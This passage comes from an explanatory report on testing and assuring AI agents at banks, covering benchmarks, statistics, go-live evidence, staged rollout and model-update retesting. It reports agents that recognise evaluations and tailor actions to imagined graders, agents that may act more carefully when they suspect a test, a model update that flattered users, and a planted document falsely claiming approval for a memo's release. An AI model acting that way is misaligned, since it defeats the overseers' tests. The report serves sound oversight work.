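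A grader built on the same model as the agent is especially likely to share its errors. One of Huyut's set-ups had a second copy of the model review each action before it took effect. This cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% overall, but the agents got the withdrawal rule right 67% of the time with or without the reviewer. Huyut thinks the reviewer probably miscounted the days in the same way as the agent.

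A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a well-known customer-service benchmark in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. After they removed those tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly.

### Repeated runs

One successful run proves little, because an agent can succeed on a case today and fail on it tomorrow. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that it succeeds in eight independent runs out of eight is

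0.9⁸ = 43%

Researchers call this kind of figure pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. To estimate it from eight recorded runs, of which c succeeded, Rupawalla calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(8, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If an agent passes a case six times out of eight, pass² is 15/28, or 54%, and pass⁸ is zero. Each model in *Bank-World* attempted every task eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement.

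| Model | Single assignments passed | Passed all eight times | Conversational tasks passed | Passed all eight times | Payments that broke approval rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 36.5% | 1 of 25 | 17 of 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 44.0% | 2 of 25 | 11 of 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 36.5% | 0 of 25 | 0 of 67 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 42.5% | 5 of 25 | 13 of 63 |

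The last column counts the attempts in which the agent made a payment, across nine conversational tasks that Rupawalla audited. Five of Sol's 13 breaches were payments $20.47 below the approved amount, which are less alarming than payments with no approval. Grok broke no approval rule but completed fewer single assignments than any other model, so a bank that chose by completion rate would have overlooked it.

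The averages also don't show how each model's successes were spread across assignments. Sol passed 8 of the 25 assignments on all eight attempts and never passed 5 others. If it had a 55% chance on every assignment, it would pass a given one eight times in a row less than 1% of the time. A bank that finds such a pattern can give the agent the kinds of cases it consistently handles well and keep the rest for staff.

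The banks were simulated, and the results do not predict how any real deployment will perform. Rupawalla works for a private company, Arcanum Labs, and has not made the task environments and graders public, so outsiders can't fully check the grading.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the bank runs the agent n times and it never tries to contact a customer. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

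(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to the bank's 12,000 failed payments a month.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 3,750 |
| 300 | 1% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | 1 |

One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Paduraru and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every such rate, using either the Wilson method or an exact method.

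The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble live work and that the grader misses nothing. These assumptions often fail:

- **Repeated cases:** 300 runs might consist of ten cases run 30 times each. If the case largely determines whether the agent fails, the bank has really made ten observations, and the upper bound is 26%. Rupawalla allowed for this problem by keeping each task's eight attempts together in the calculations. The resulting 95% interval for Sol's 55% runs from 39.5% to 70%. If the 200 attempts were independent, it would run from about 48% to 62%.
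- **Unrepresentative cases:** A test set with no hostile letters gives no information about hostile letters. Paduraru and colleagues also propose searching for the smallest change to an input, or the mildest tool fault, that makes an agent break a contract. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but its results can't be used to estimate how often the failure occurs.
- **Missed failures:** If the grader detects only 80% of violations, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), so 300 clean runs support 1.25% instead of 1%.
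- **Selective reporting:** An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs. If the supplier tries five times and reports only the best batch, the chance rises to 22%.

It would take about 36,000 representative runs to show by sampling alone that the agent would contact no more than one customer a month. For limits this strict, the bank should rely on controls outside the model and test them directly. For example, an engineer can check in an afternoon that the agent has no email tool and that its server has no route to outside email.

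The bank should therefore run the prohibited-action cases twice in an isolated copy of its systems, once with the gates off to measure how often the agent attempts a forbidden action, and once with them on to check whether they stop the attempts. If the agent makes an attempt in at most 1% of cases and the gates miss at most 1% of attempts, at most about one case a month gets through. This estimate assumes that the two failures are unrelated, which may be untrue if an attacker steers the agent towards a route the gates don't cover.

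### Measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton developed twelve measures based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times.

| Group | What the measures cover | A question about the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, kinds of action, order of actions, and resources used | Does the same failed payment get the same repair each time? |
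| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Does it cope if the directory starts writing dates differently? |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two | Is it less confident about the repairs it gets wrong? |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how much harm follows | How many runs break a limit, and how badly? |

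Consistency of results is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. Five failures out of five also score 1, because the agent is reliably wrong, so the bank has to read this figure beside the success rate.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency of results stayed low. Most models coped with tool faults injected with a probability of 20%, but many did worse on reworded requests. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on general research tasks they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some were worse. A bank that plans to send low-confidence cases to staff may therefore miss errors, because the agent may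 be confident in its wrong answers.

The newest models broke fewer rules on the customer-service tasks, which are closer to a bank's work. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. An AI model judged these violations. The researchers tested only one harness per benchmark, so the results may not carry over to other set-ups. They also accept that another group could reasonably choose different measures.

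### Floors

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits one violation of the highest severity in every hundred runs still scores 0.99, so they make it a hard constraint that safety must not deteriorate.

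The bank should set its floors before the first run, as Hsu and colleagues advise, or it will be tempted to set them just below whatever the agent achieves. Song requires every repeated trial to pass for rules on safety and missing evidence, and a pass rate of at least 95% for rules on quality. Requiring every trial to pass is less strict than it looks if there are few trials. Eight passes out of eight on one case are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, so a floor should specify the number of trials as well as the result.

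### Hidden test sets

Engineers who know the test cases can adjust the agent's instructions until it passes them, without making it better at anything else. Song therefore reserves some expert-labelled cases for the final check before release. If anyone inspects a reserved case to fix a fault, that case joins the ordinary test set and a new one replaces it. For benchmarks that several institutions share, Hsu and colleagues propose a hidden set of scenarios that changes over time. They also recommend investigating unusual successes, which may mean the agent has found the answers or a way to fool the grader.

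### When live work differs from the test

The same model can behave differently in another harness. Huyut ran four models in five harnesses on the same 156 cases. One model ranked first when a second copy reviewed its actions, handling 93.6% of cases correctly. It ranked last, at 82.1%, when it could reach the bank's manual only through a search tool. Another model's results barely changed. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). All four were open models that a bank could run on its own computers, so the strongest commercial models may respond differently. Still, the bank should not accept a supplier's test of a model in one harness as evidence of how it will behave in another.

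A test that replays recorded tool answers in a fixed order breaks if the agent reads the directory before the payment record instead of after it, so Song's test tools return the answer that matches each request. She also keeps the gaps and contradictions found in real records, because an agent that has seen only tidy data may mishandle a blank field. Simulated customers and graders can have the same blind spots, so she confirms any improvement on a small share of live work.

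An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. In an early run of one *Bank-World* task, Gemini had to credit a customer $204. It reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one" and posted credits of $121 and $83. Either one credit or two was acceptable, but the agent had based its choice on an imagined grading rule. In another early run, an agent described an email as "likely planted". Rupawalla then removed some of the obvious clues. In one task, such speculation appeared in both successful and failed runs, so it did not reliably help the agents.

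An agent might be more careful when it suspects that a bank is testing it. Cases copied from real work, with ordinary names and amounts, make tests harder to recognise. The bank can also search the agent's recorded reasoning for mentions of a test, though finding none is only weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect one. A better check is to compare test results with a sample of live cases that staff grade by hand. If the agent does noticeably worse in live use, the bank should stop relying on the test, whatever the cause.

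### Evaluation terms

| Question | What the bank and supplier agree | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Bank staff who did not build the agent choose and run the cases. The supplier may also run its own. | The builders test only the faults they thought of. |
| On what data? | The bank uses copies of past cases, with personal details replaced and errors left in. The supplier may not train on them. | Tidy data hides failures, or the agent learns the answers. |
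| With what access? | The bank gets the same versions, tools and permissions as in live use, a log of every step, and an isolated copy with gates it can switch off. | The bank tests a different agent, or can't distinguish a careful agent from a good gate. |
| How many runs? | The bank sets the number and the floors in advance, and both companies report every batch. | The supplier repeats the test until it passes. |
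| Who sees the failures? | The bank sees every failed run in full. It decides which hidden cases to show the supplier, and then replaces them. | A pass rate conceals one serious breach, or the supplier tunes the agent to the test. |

A hospital would probably use invented patients, because free-text notes are hard to anonymise.

Suppliers may resist the access terms, partly because an isolated copy costs money to run. If the supplier refuses to let the bank switch off the gates, the bank can still test the whole service, but it will not know how much the service depends on those gates.

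A bank cannot easily keep test cases secret from a supplier that hosts the agent, because every case passes through the supplier's servers. The bank should therefore treat every case it sends as known to the supplier, and write new ones for the next test.

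## The evidence to assemble before an agent goes live

Suppose the bank's engineers have finished testing the payments agent, and Ruth Adeyemi, who runs the payments department, has to decide whether operators can start using it. Besides the test results, she needs to know whether the agent she is approving is the one the engineers tested, whether its credential matches its operating boundary, and whether anyone can stop it. A go-live file puts this evidence in one place. The OCC does not require such a file, but National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists related considerations for banks, including testing controls, keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant actions, and having procedures to suspend a system or reverse harm.

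### What goes into the file

| Item | Question | What the bank files for the payments agent | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment inventory | What exactly is going live? | Versions of the model, instructions, harness and tools, and the owner's name | Configuration |
| Operating boundary | What may the agent do? | The signed statement of its tier, domain, actions and controls | Document |
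| Credentials as configured | What could the agent do? | An export of every permission its credential carries | Configuration |
| Data sources | What does it rely on? | The payment record, saved payees and account directory, with an owner for each | Configuration |
| Test results | Does it stay within its limits and do good work? | Every batch of runs, including the failures, beside the floors set beforehand | Measured |
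| Reviewer results | Would an operator stop a bad repair? | The share of planted errors that operators caught | Measured |
| Reconstructed case | Could the bank explain a decision six months later? | One payment that an investigator traced using only the logs | Measured |
| Supplier terms | What has the model company promised? | The signed agreement, with a list of missing clauses | Document |
| Stop and recovery drill | Can staff stop the agent and carry on without it? | The time of the agent's last action, and how long staff took to deal with unfinished cases | Measured |
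| Open risks | What is still wrong or unknown? | Each known weakness, with an owner and a deadline | Attested |
| Signatory | Who decided? | Adeyemi's signature on this version of the file | Attested |

The drill covers the return to manual work as well as the stop switch. Suppose staff stop the agent at 09:00 with 30 repairs half drafted. Somebody has to find those cases, and the department has to draft the day's 400 repairs by hand. At 12 minutes per repair, three people working six productive hours each can draft 90. If only three people still know how to do the work, the bank should find that out in the drill, before a real failure.

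The list of open risks should rarely be empty. The bank knows, for example, that it might not notice if its supplier changes the model without changing the version name. Adeyemi can accept a risk like that in writing, but she can't accept a failed floor, because floors would no longer be requirements if a manager could waive them.

Her signature also settles who will respond when something goes wrong. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an agent that began to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how they would detect a failure and who would be alerted, nobody knew.

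### Labelling each fact by its source

The last column of the table uses the origin labels that Hsu and colleagues propose. The same fact can carry any of the five. For the claim that staff can stop the payments agent, the evidence might be:

- **Measured:** in a drill, the agent made its last call 40 seconds after staff pressed the switch.
- **Configuration:** the platform's settings list this agent under the switch.
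- **Document:** the operating manual describes the switch.
- **Attested:** the platform manager confirms that it works.
- **Absent:** nobody has provided anything.

The order is only a rough guide to how strong each piece of evidence is. A drill from March, before engineers moved the agent to a new server, may be weaker evidence than today's settings. A useful file therefore includes the date of every entry and the version of the agent it concerns.

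"Absent" can also mean either that evidence is missing or that it isn't needed. A missing record of limits on sub-agents is a gap if the agent can create sub-agents, and irrelevant if it can't. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor that separates these cases, using four categories: confirmed findings, reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that do not apply. When the auditor could not inspect an agent's private settings, it listed the evidence someone would need to supply instead of assuming the settings were fine.

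### When the policy and the credential disagree

Suppose the bank's policy gives the payments agent read-only access to customer records, but the export shows that its credential also has permission to change addresses, because an engineer copied a role designed for branch staff. The file records both facts with their labels, so the conflict stays visible. A profile based only on documents and settings can't establish what the credential allows in practice, so the bank has to test it by using the credential to try to change a test customer's address.

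If the change goes through, the claimed boundary does not exist, and the engineers narrow the role, export the permissions again and repeat the test. If the gateway blocks the change, customers are protected for now, but by one control instead of the two described in the policy. The engineers should still narrow the role, and the bank should list the excess permission as an open risk until they do. If the customer system rejects the change, the export was misleading, and the bank should find out why before it trusts the rest of the export.

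Amending the policy to allow writing would make the documents agree but would not solve the problem, because the bank would have expanded the agent's permissions to match an engineer's mistake without testing the agent with those permissions.

### Three assurance levels

A file full of labels is hard to compare with another, so Hsu and colleagues summarise the strength of the evidence in three levels.

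| Level | Who produces the evidence | What the institution can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The institution compiles its own documents and settings, and runs nothing | What it believes it has installed | Whether any of it works |
| 2, validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions it tested | Whether an outsider would find the same |
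| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report | The same, on independent evidence | How the agent compares with others |

The institution gives a level to each of the four axes in the operating boundary: autonomy tier (T), operating domain (O), action classes (A) and control envelope (C). The headline is the lowest of the four. Suppose the bank tested its operators and its domain cases itself, hired an outside firm to test the agent's permissions, and has only documents for the other controls. Then

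headline = min(T, O, A, C) = min(2, 2, 3, 1) = 1

An average would give 2, and a reader might conclude that somebody had tested everything. The untested axis includes the stop switch and the logs, which the bank would need if its other tests had missed something. The rule's drawback is that an outside test of one axis doesn't raise the headline while another axis stays at Level 1, so the profile shows all four levels beside the headline.

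A level describes the evidence about an agent, not the agent's quality. An agent that drafts mediocre repairs could reach Level 3 if its floors allow them. Even at Level 3, the bank has to supply some of the evidence, because its approval logs are the only way to tell whether operators are really reviewing the agent's work.

A separate comparability flag shows that an independent assessor has also tested the profile's agent on hidden scenarios in a shared environment. Two banks can compare flagged results because the test conditions were the same. But the shared environment isn't either bank's own, so a good result there does not raise the assurance level, and even the top-scoring agent could have a headline of 1.

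### Assurance cases and evidence packs

A profile records what the bank has checked, but it does not require the bank to explain why those checks are enough. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often supply that explanation in a structured assurance case, which links a claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. For the payments agent, a short case might look like this:

- **Claim:** no customer receives a message because of the agent.
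- **Argument:** a message could arise in only three ways, and the bank has dealt with each.
- **The agent sends it.** The agent has no email tool, and a test message from its server failed.
- **Another system sends it.** Engineers listed every program that reads the agent's notes and tested each one for automatic letters.
- **A member of staff sends it because of a note.** The evidence is a rule that staff must check the payment record first, which is only a document.

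An assurance case lets a reviewer challenge the argument itself. She might ask whether the overnight program that resubmits payments can trigger a confirmation text, or point out that the evidence for the last route is weak. Neither gap would stand out in a list of 55 controls. But an assurance case takes skill to write, and two banks may argue the same claim so differently that nobody can compare their cases. A bank might therefore write one only for the few claims that would do the most harm if they were false.

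*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) organises evidence by capability, so that a bank can reuse it. A capability is a bounded set of actions with stated authority, constraints and evidence. For example, the refund agent and the payments agent could share the capability "look up a record and cite it". Each capability has an evidence pack, which sets out how the capability can fail, the tests and thresholds for each kind of failure, the signs to monitor, and the changes that require a new review. The business team builds the pack and runs the tests. A separate risk team, which banks call the second line of defence, challenges the methods and approves the thresholds. When something goes wrong with one agent, the bank adds a test to the pack, and every agent that uses the capability benefits.

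By default, a new agent inherits the evidence already gathered for its capabilities. Before approving the agent, the bank considers whether approved capabilities and patterns of work cover it, which risk tier it belongs in, whether it needs stronger controls than earlier agents, and whether its logs are good enough for the bank to enforce the rules in live use. The payments agent might inherit the refund agent's lookup tests but need a stricter threshold, because a wrong account number sends a payment to the wrong person.

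The bank must still test the capabilities together. Szpruch and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent drafts a credit memo and reads a third-party document that falsely states that the credit committee has approved the memo's release. A test of document retrieval alone might pass, since the agent found and cited the document correctly. The danger arises only when the agent can also release memos. They propose making release impossible without an authenticated approval record, and testing this with normal and hostile cases before deployment.

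Hsu and colleagues agree that packs can make profiles easier to produce but can't replace them, because a new combination of capabilities can fail in new ways. Szpruch is an author of both papers, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. Heads of model risk at several banks reviewed the evidence-pack paper before publication, but it offers worked examples and no results from live use.

### From past cases to full use

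Some evidence can only be gathered once the agent is doing real work, so the bank should release the agent in stages. Hsu and colleagues list staged rollout and parallel running as controls. The figures below are examples for the payments agent.

| Stage | What happens | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The agent drafts repairs for 1,200 old payments in an isolated copy of the bank's systems | Every floor passes and at least 97% of repairs are right | Any floor fails |
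| Parallel running | For ten working days it drafts repairs for live payments, but nobody uses them | At least 97% are right, and nothing the agent did changed a live system | A write reaches a live system |
| Limited pilot | For 20 working days operators use its drafts for 40 randomly chosen payments a day | Every floor passes, operators catch at least 37 of 40 planted errors, and a stop drill succeeds | A forbidden action takes effect, or operators release two wrong payments |
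| Full use | Operators use its drafts for all 400 payments a day | Not applicable | Operators' detection rate falls below its floor, or staff cannot stop the agent in a drill |

In the first stage, the agent attempts each old case afresh instead of replaying a logged decision. The isolated copy has to contain the records as they stood on the day each payment failed. Otherwise the account directory may already include the staff's correction, which would make the agent look better than it is. The staff's repairs can also be wrong, so someone should check the cases where the agent disagrees with them.

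Parallel running exposes the agent to current operating problems, such as blank fields and slow systems. It saves no labour, because staff still repair every payment themselves. If staff and the agent disagree on 5% of 4,000 payments, a third person must judge 200 cases, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. That person should not know which repair came from the agent.

The bank also needs a rule for urgent disagreements. If the agent's unused draft suggests that an operator is about to pay the wrong J. Patel, the bank has information that could prevent the mistake. A hospital would face a harder version of this problem if an agent on trial spotted a dangerous drug combination that the doctor had missed. In both cases, a named person should see serious disagreements at once, even though this makes the comparison less reliable.

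Neither stage tests the operators' approval, because nobody approves the agent's work in either. The pilot file therefore records that there are no reviewer results yet, and Adeyemi's first signature covers only the pilot. She signs again, on a fuller file, before full use. The pilot may overstate how well operators catch errors, because two people sharing 40 repairs a day have time to look closely, while at full volume four operators each handle 100. The bank should therefore plant errors again in the first month of full use.

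Choosing payments at random makes the pilot resemble later work. Restricting it to payments under £500 would limit losses, but the bank would learn little about how the agent handles a £9,000 repair. A bank could start with small payments and raise the limit during the pilot.

A date in the project plan does not count as an exit condition. Each stage also needs a maximum length and volume. Otherwise, a team that likes the agent may "temporarily" raise the pilot from 40 payments a day to 200, leaving the bank with an agent in nearly full use without the file to support it.

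### Evidence from a shared platform

Building agents on one shared platform changes how much work an institution must do to assemble this evidence. Hsu and colleagues cite the American bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are reportedly building agents. At that scale, nobody could assemble a separate evidence file from scratch for each agent.

Each agent's profile can rely on the platform's, so the bank need not retest the shared controls for every agent. Suppose testing one agent's data separation, logging and stop switch takes four staff days, which comes to 800 days for 200 agents. If the bank instead spends 40 days testing the platform thoroughly and half a day per agent confirming that it uses the platform's controls, the total is 140 days. An independent assessor can verify the platform once at Level 3, while most of the agents' own profiles stay at Level 1 and come largely from the platform's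 records. The bank can then pay for stronger evidence on the riskiest agents. The platform's profile covers only containment, so the bank still has to test whether each agent does its job well.

Sharing also concentrates risk. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being given a credential that is too broad. If teams set up 200 agents separately, the bank should expect about two faulty ones, with an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If all 200 take their credentials from one template with a 1% chance of the same fault, the expected number is still two, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 200. Hsu and colleagues warn that such a fault could affect every agent at once without appearing in any agent's individual profile.

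A bank can reduce this risk by testing a random sample of agents without relying on the platform's records, and by releasing platform changes to a few low-risk agents first. It also needs a way to cut off agents from outside the platform, such as having the payment system refuse their credentials. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that running hostile tests across a large fleet of agents is still an open problem.

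### Cost, self-assessment and paperwork

The cost objection is fair for small agents, since assembling eleven items for a tool that suggests email subject lines would take more time than the tool saves. The usual reply is to match the evidence to the risk, with a Level 1 inventory for every agent and a full file for those that can move money, contact customers or affect someone's care. Nobody has published good figures on what either costs. Szpruch and colleagues warn that without stable catalogues, reliable logs and disciplined change control, reuse may only move the work elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues would abandon their programme at an early stage if Level 1 profiles proved expensive or did not help anyone make decisions.

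Software can assemble some of this evidence. Levy and Berger's auditor, itself built on an AI model, reached the expected decision in all six scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios and the expected findings themselves. They also acknowledge that the auditor can drift or break, like the agents it checks.

Self-assessment is a harder problem. Levels 1 and 2 rest on the bank's own account of itself, and the bank gains from describing its agent as low-risk and well controlled. Labelling the evidence as self-produced doesn't make it accurate. Level 3 helps only if the assessor is independent, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who would qualify, which conflicts of interest would disqualify a firm, or whether a registry should spot-check profiles. Inside the bank, a separate risk team can challenge the file, but Szpruch and colleagues warn that if the team writes detailed standards for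 every control, it ends up designing what it is supposed to criticise. The best protection available now is probably to keep the test inputs and versions so that an examiner can rerun a test herself.

The most serious objection is that a complete file can stop people from thinking. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that caused the loss. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe, and the work became a paperwork exercise. A bank that has already announced its agent's launch date could make the same mistake.

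The bank can look for signs of this problem, though a better template would not cure it. Hsu and colleagues count Level 2 testing as a success if it produces findings that surprise the institution, such as a control that exists only in a document. The bank can record what it changed because of each file. If ten files in a row led to no changes, someone should check whether anybody is looking for problems. Before she signs, Adeyemi can choose one line of the file and ask to watch its evidence being produced again. If she picks the permissions export and the engineers need three days to find out how to run it, she has a reason to doubt the other lines.

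## Repeating assurance after a change

Ruth Adeyemi signed the go-live file for one version of the payments agent. Suppose four months later the model's host announces a replacement model, an engineer rewrites two sentences of the instructions, and half the operators are new. The agent keeps its name and its entry in the register, but the file no longer matches the deployment. The bank has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

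### What can change, and who would notice

An invalidation list settles this before anything changes. The bank can give each kind of change one of three responses:

- **No retest:** the bank records the change and confirms that it did only what the engineers intended.
- **Partial retest:** the bank reruns the tests and floors that depend on the changed part.
- **Full retest:** the bank repeats the go-live evidence, including parallel running and a pilot.

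| Change | Who notices | Retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model:** the host replaces the version | Engineers, from the host's notice or a new version name in the logs | Full | Any behaviour may differ. |
| **Instructions:** two sentences reworded | The engineer who edits them | Partial, but with every test scenario | Every scenario depends on the instructions, while tools and permissions stay the same. |
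| **Tools:** a new version of the notes tool | The platform team | Partial | Its fields or error messages may differ. A tool for a forbidden class of action needs a full retest. |
| **Credentials:** a renewed certificate | The identity team | None | An export shows the same permissions. Wider ones need a full retest. |
| **Sources:** the account directory writes dates differently | The directory's owner, who may not know that the agent uses it | Partial | Only some repairs rely on those dates. Daily updates to entries need no retest. |
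| **Memory:** the agent may now reuse notes from earlier cases | The engineer who switches it on | Full | One case can now affect another, which no earlier test covered. |
| **Rules:** version 13 of the repair rules | The policy team | Partial | Replaying saved decisions shows which ones change. |
| **Reviewers:** half the operators are new | The payments manager | Partial, with planted errors | The agent is the same, but other people earned the old detection rate. |
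| **Owner:** Adeyemi moves to another department | Human resources | None | Her successor reads and signs the file, and the bank checks that alerts reach her. |
| **Volume:** 600 failed payments a day instead of 400 | Nobody, unless someone has set an alert | Partial | The four operators can review only 480. |
| **Use:** the agent starts repairing euro payments | The manager who asked for it | Full | The old evidence covers only sterling. |

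A list like this usually fails in its second column. The bank's release system can block new instructions or tools that have not been retested, but it has no control over a directory that another department runs, and volume can grow by 2% a week without anyone making a decision. Each row therefore needs an alert or a named person whose job includes reporting the change.

Hsu and colleagues want the invalidation list to be machine-readable. Their list also cancels earlier assurance when the model changes, the agent enters a new domain or it gains a more consequential class of action. They are stricter about a change of owner, which ordinarily voids the profile. Rerunning scenarios would reveal nothing about Adeyemi's successor, so the sensible reading is that the bank reissues the profile on the old evidence with a new signature. They are also stricter about instructions, because any change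 to the harness that could alter tested behaviour voids the profile.

Their examples do not include changes in payment volume or reviewers, but these matter too. At 600 payments a day, operators could start approving by reflex, which would break the T2 claim even with no change to the software. Hsu and colleagues still list which changes need a full evaluation as an open question.

A material change to a shared platform voids the platform's profile and the profile of every agent that relies on it. If 200 agents each need half a day of checks, one update takes 100 staff days, and managers will be tempted to call the update immaterial. Hsu and colleagues therefore expect a platform to record which agents depend on which components, so that an update to one tool affects only the agents that use it.

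### How much behaviour changes between versions

The evidence on financial decisions is limited, but it gives some reason to repeat checks after a model change. In the study of 32 invented cases described earlier, Han found that the third and fourth releases of Claude Opus each differed from the original decisions in a few cases, but not in the same ones. A bank that compared only the totals would have seen no change between those two releases. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". That may be an improvement, but Han does not treat the differences as a ranking of quality. For the payments agent, more caution would mean more cases left for staff.

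Two incidents in 2025 show that suppliers can also miss harmful changes. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's usual tests had looked good, but none measured that fault. In August and September, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse without any new model release, so a bank watching only for new version names would have missed the problem.

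### One model update, tested case by case

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 scenarios for the payments agent on both the old model and its replacement, with everything else the same. The old version passes 950 and the new one passes 930.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| **Old version fails** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

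The 920 scenarios with the same result under both versions say nothing about which version is better. The comparison rests on the 80 that changed. If the versions were equally good, a changed scenario would be as likely to improve as to get worse, so the bank would expect about 40 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from that even split:

(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400 / 80 = 5.0

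If the two versions performed equally well, a value this large or larger would occur about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), so the new version is probably worse. Using the same scenarios for both versions made the test more sensitive. If the bank had compared 95% with 93% as though they came from separate sets of scenarios, p would have been about 0.06.

The size of the fall matters more than the p-value. The 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 3.75 percentage points. The scenarios are deliberately hard and don't resemble live work, but if they did, that would mean between 30 and 450 extra failures among 12,000 payments a month. The bank should decide beforehand how large a fall it can tolerate, and accept an update only if the whole interval stays within that limit. If the limit were two points, for example, this update would fail because the interval extends to 3.75.

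The same rule protects the bank from tests that are too small. If five of 100 scenarios newly fail and three newly pass, the pass rate again falls by two points, but p is about 0.5. A team could then report "no significant difference", even though a test this small could hardly have detected one.

The update may not have broken all 50 newly failed scenarios. If an agent had a random 5% chance of failing each scenario, running the same version twice would give different results on about 95 scenarios. To find the real changes, the engineers have to run the 50 several more times on both versions, which they can do only while the old version is still available.

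Suppose one of the 50 is a payment that the sanctions team is holding, and the new version drafted a repair for it. That breaks a floor, so the bank does not release the update, and would not even if the average had risen to 970. The team must not keep rerunning the scenario until it passes, but it should rerun it to find out whether the old version also drafts such repairs once in a few hundred attempts. If so, the agent already in use is below its floor, and the bank has to suspend that one too.

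Hsu and colleagues describe a payment-exceptions agent whose profile the bank suspends as soon as the supplier ships a new model. Suspension is right if the supplier has already switched the live agent to the new model. If the bank can keep the old version running, the approved deployment has not changed, and the bank can test the new model alongside it.

### Notice, fixed versions and rollback

Whether the bank can do that depends on its agreement with the supplier. The Solicitors Journal article recommends a minimum notice period before a model changes, a staging environment (a test copy of the service) for repeating validation, and a right to defer the change if the risk is unacceptable. A bank should also secure the right to keep the agent on one dated release until the bank moves it, and to return to that release afterwards.

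The notice period should be long enough for the retest. If the bank needs five working days to run and grade the scenarios, ten for parallel running and 20 for the pilot, a full retest takes 49 calendar days. If the replacement fails and the bank has to test another model, it needs 98 in total.

Companies that sell access to models publish how long they will keep each one. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days, but also gives most active models a date before which the company will not retire them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. For those launched there since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months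 or 45 days, depending on the model. The older policy, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, sets a minimum of six months. Microsoft upgrades standard deployments automatically when a version retires.

| Term | What the bank might ask for | What the published policies offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 100 days | OpenAI's six months is enough for three full retests, Anthropic's 60 days for one, and the shorter AWS period for none. |
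| Fixed version | One dated version until the bank changes it | OpenAI and Anthropic offer dated versions until retirement. |
| Test environment | The old and new versions side by side, with the bank's tools | The bank builds its own. Microsoft may upgrade a deployment before the new version is separately available in that region. |
| Deferral | Up to 90 extra days if the retest fails | OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after the shutdown date in some cases. |
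| Rollback | A return to the old version within an hour, for 30 days after the switch | Possible until retirement. Under its older policy, AWS may withdraw a retiring model from a customer that has not used it for 15 days. |

The last entry is easy to overlook. If a bank moves all its traffic to the new model and keeps the old one as a fallback, the old one may be gone after two weeks without use. Sending it a few test scenarios every day would avoid this.

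Published minimums are also weaker than contract terms. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving customers three months rather than six. A customer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice before retiring Claude Opus 4.5, but in 2025 it had given users of Claude Opus 3 about six months. If the bank's plans depend on a notice period, its agreement should state that period.

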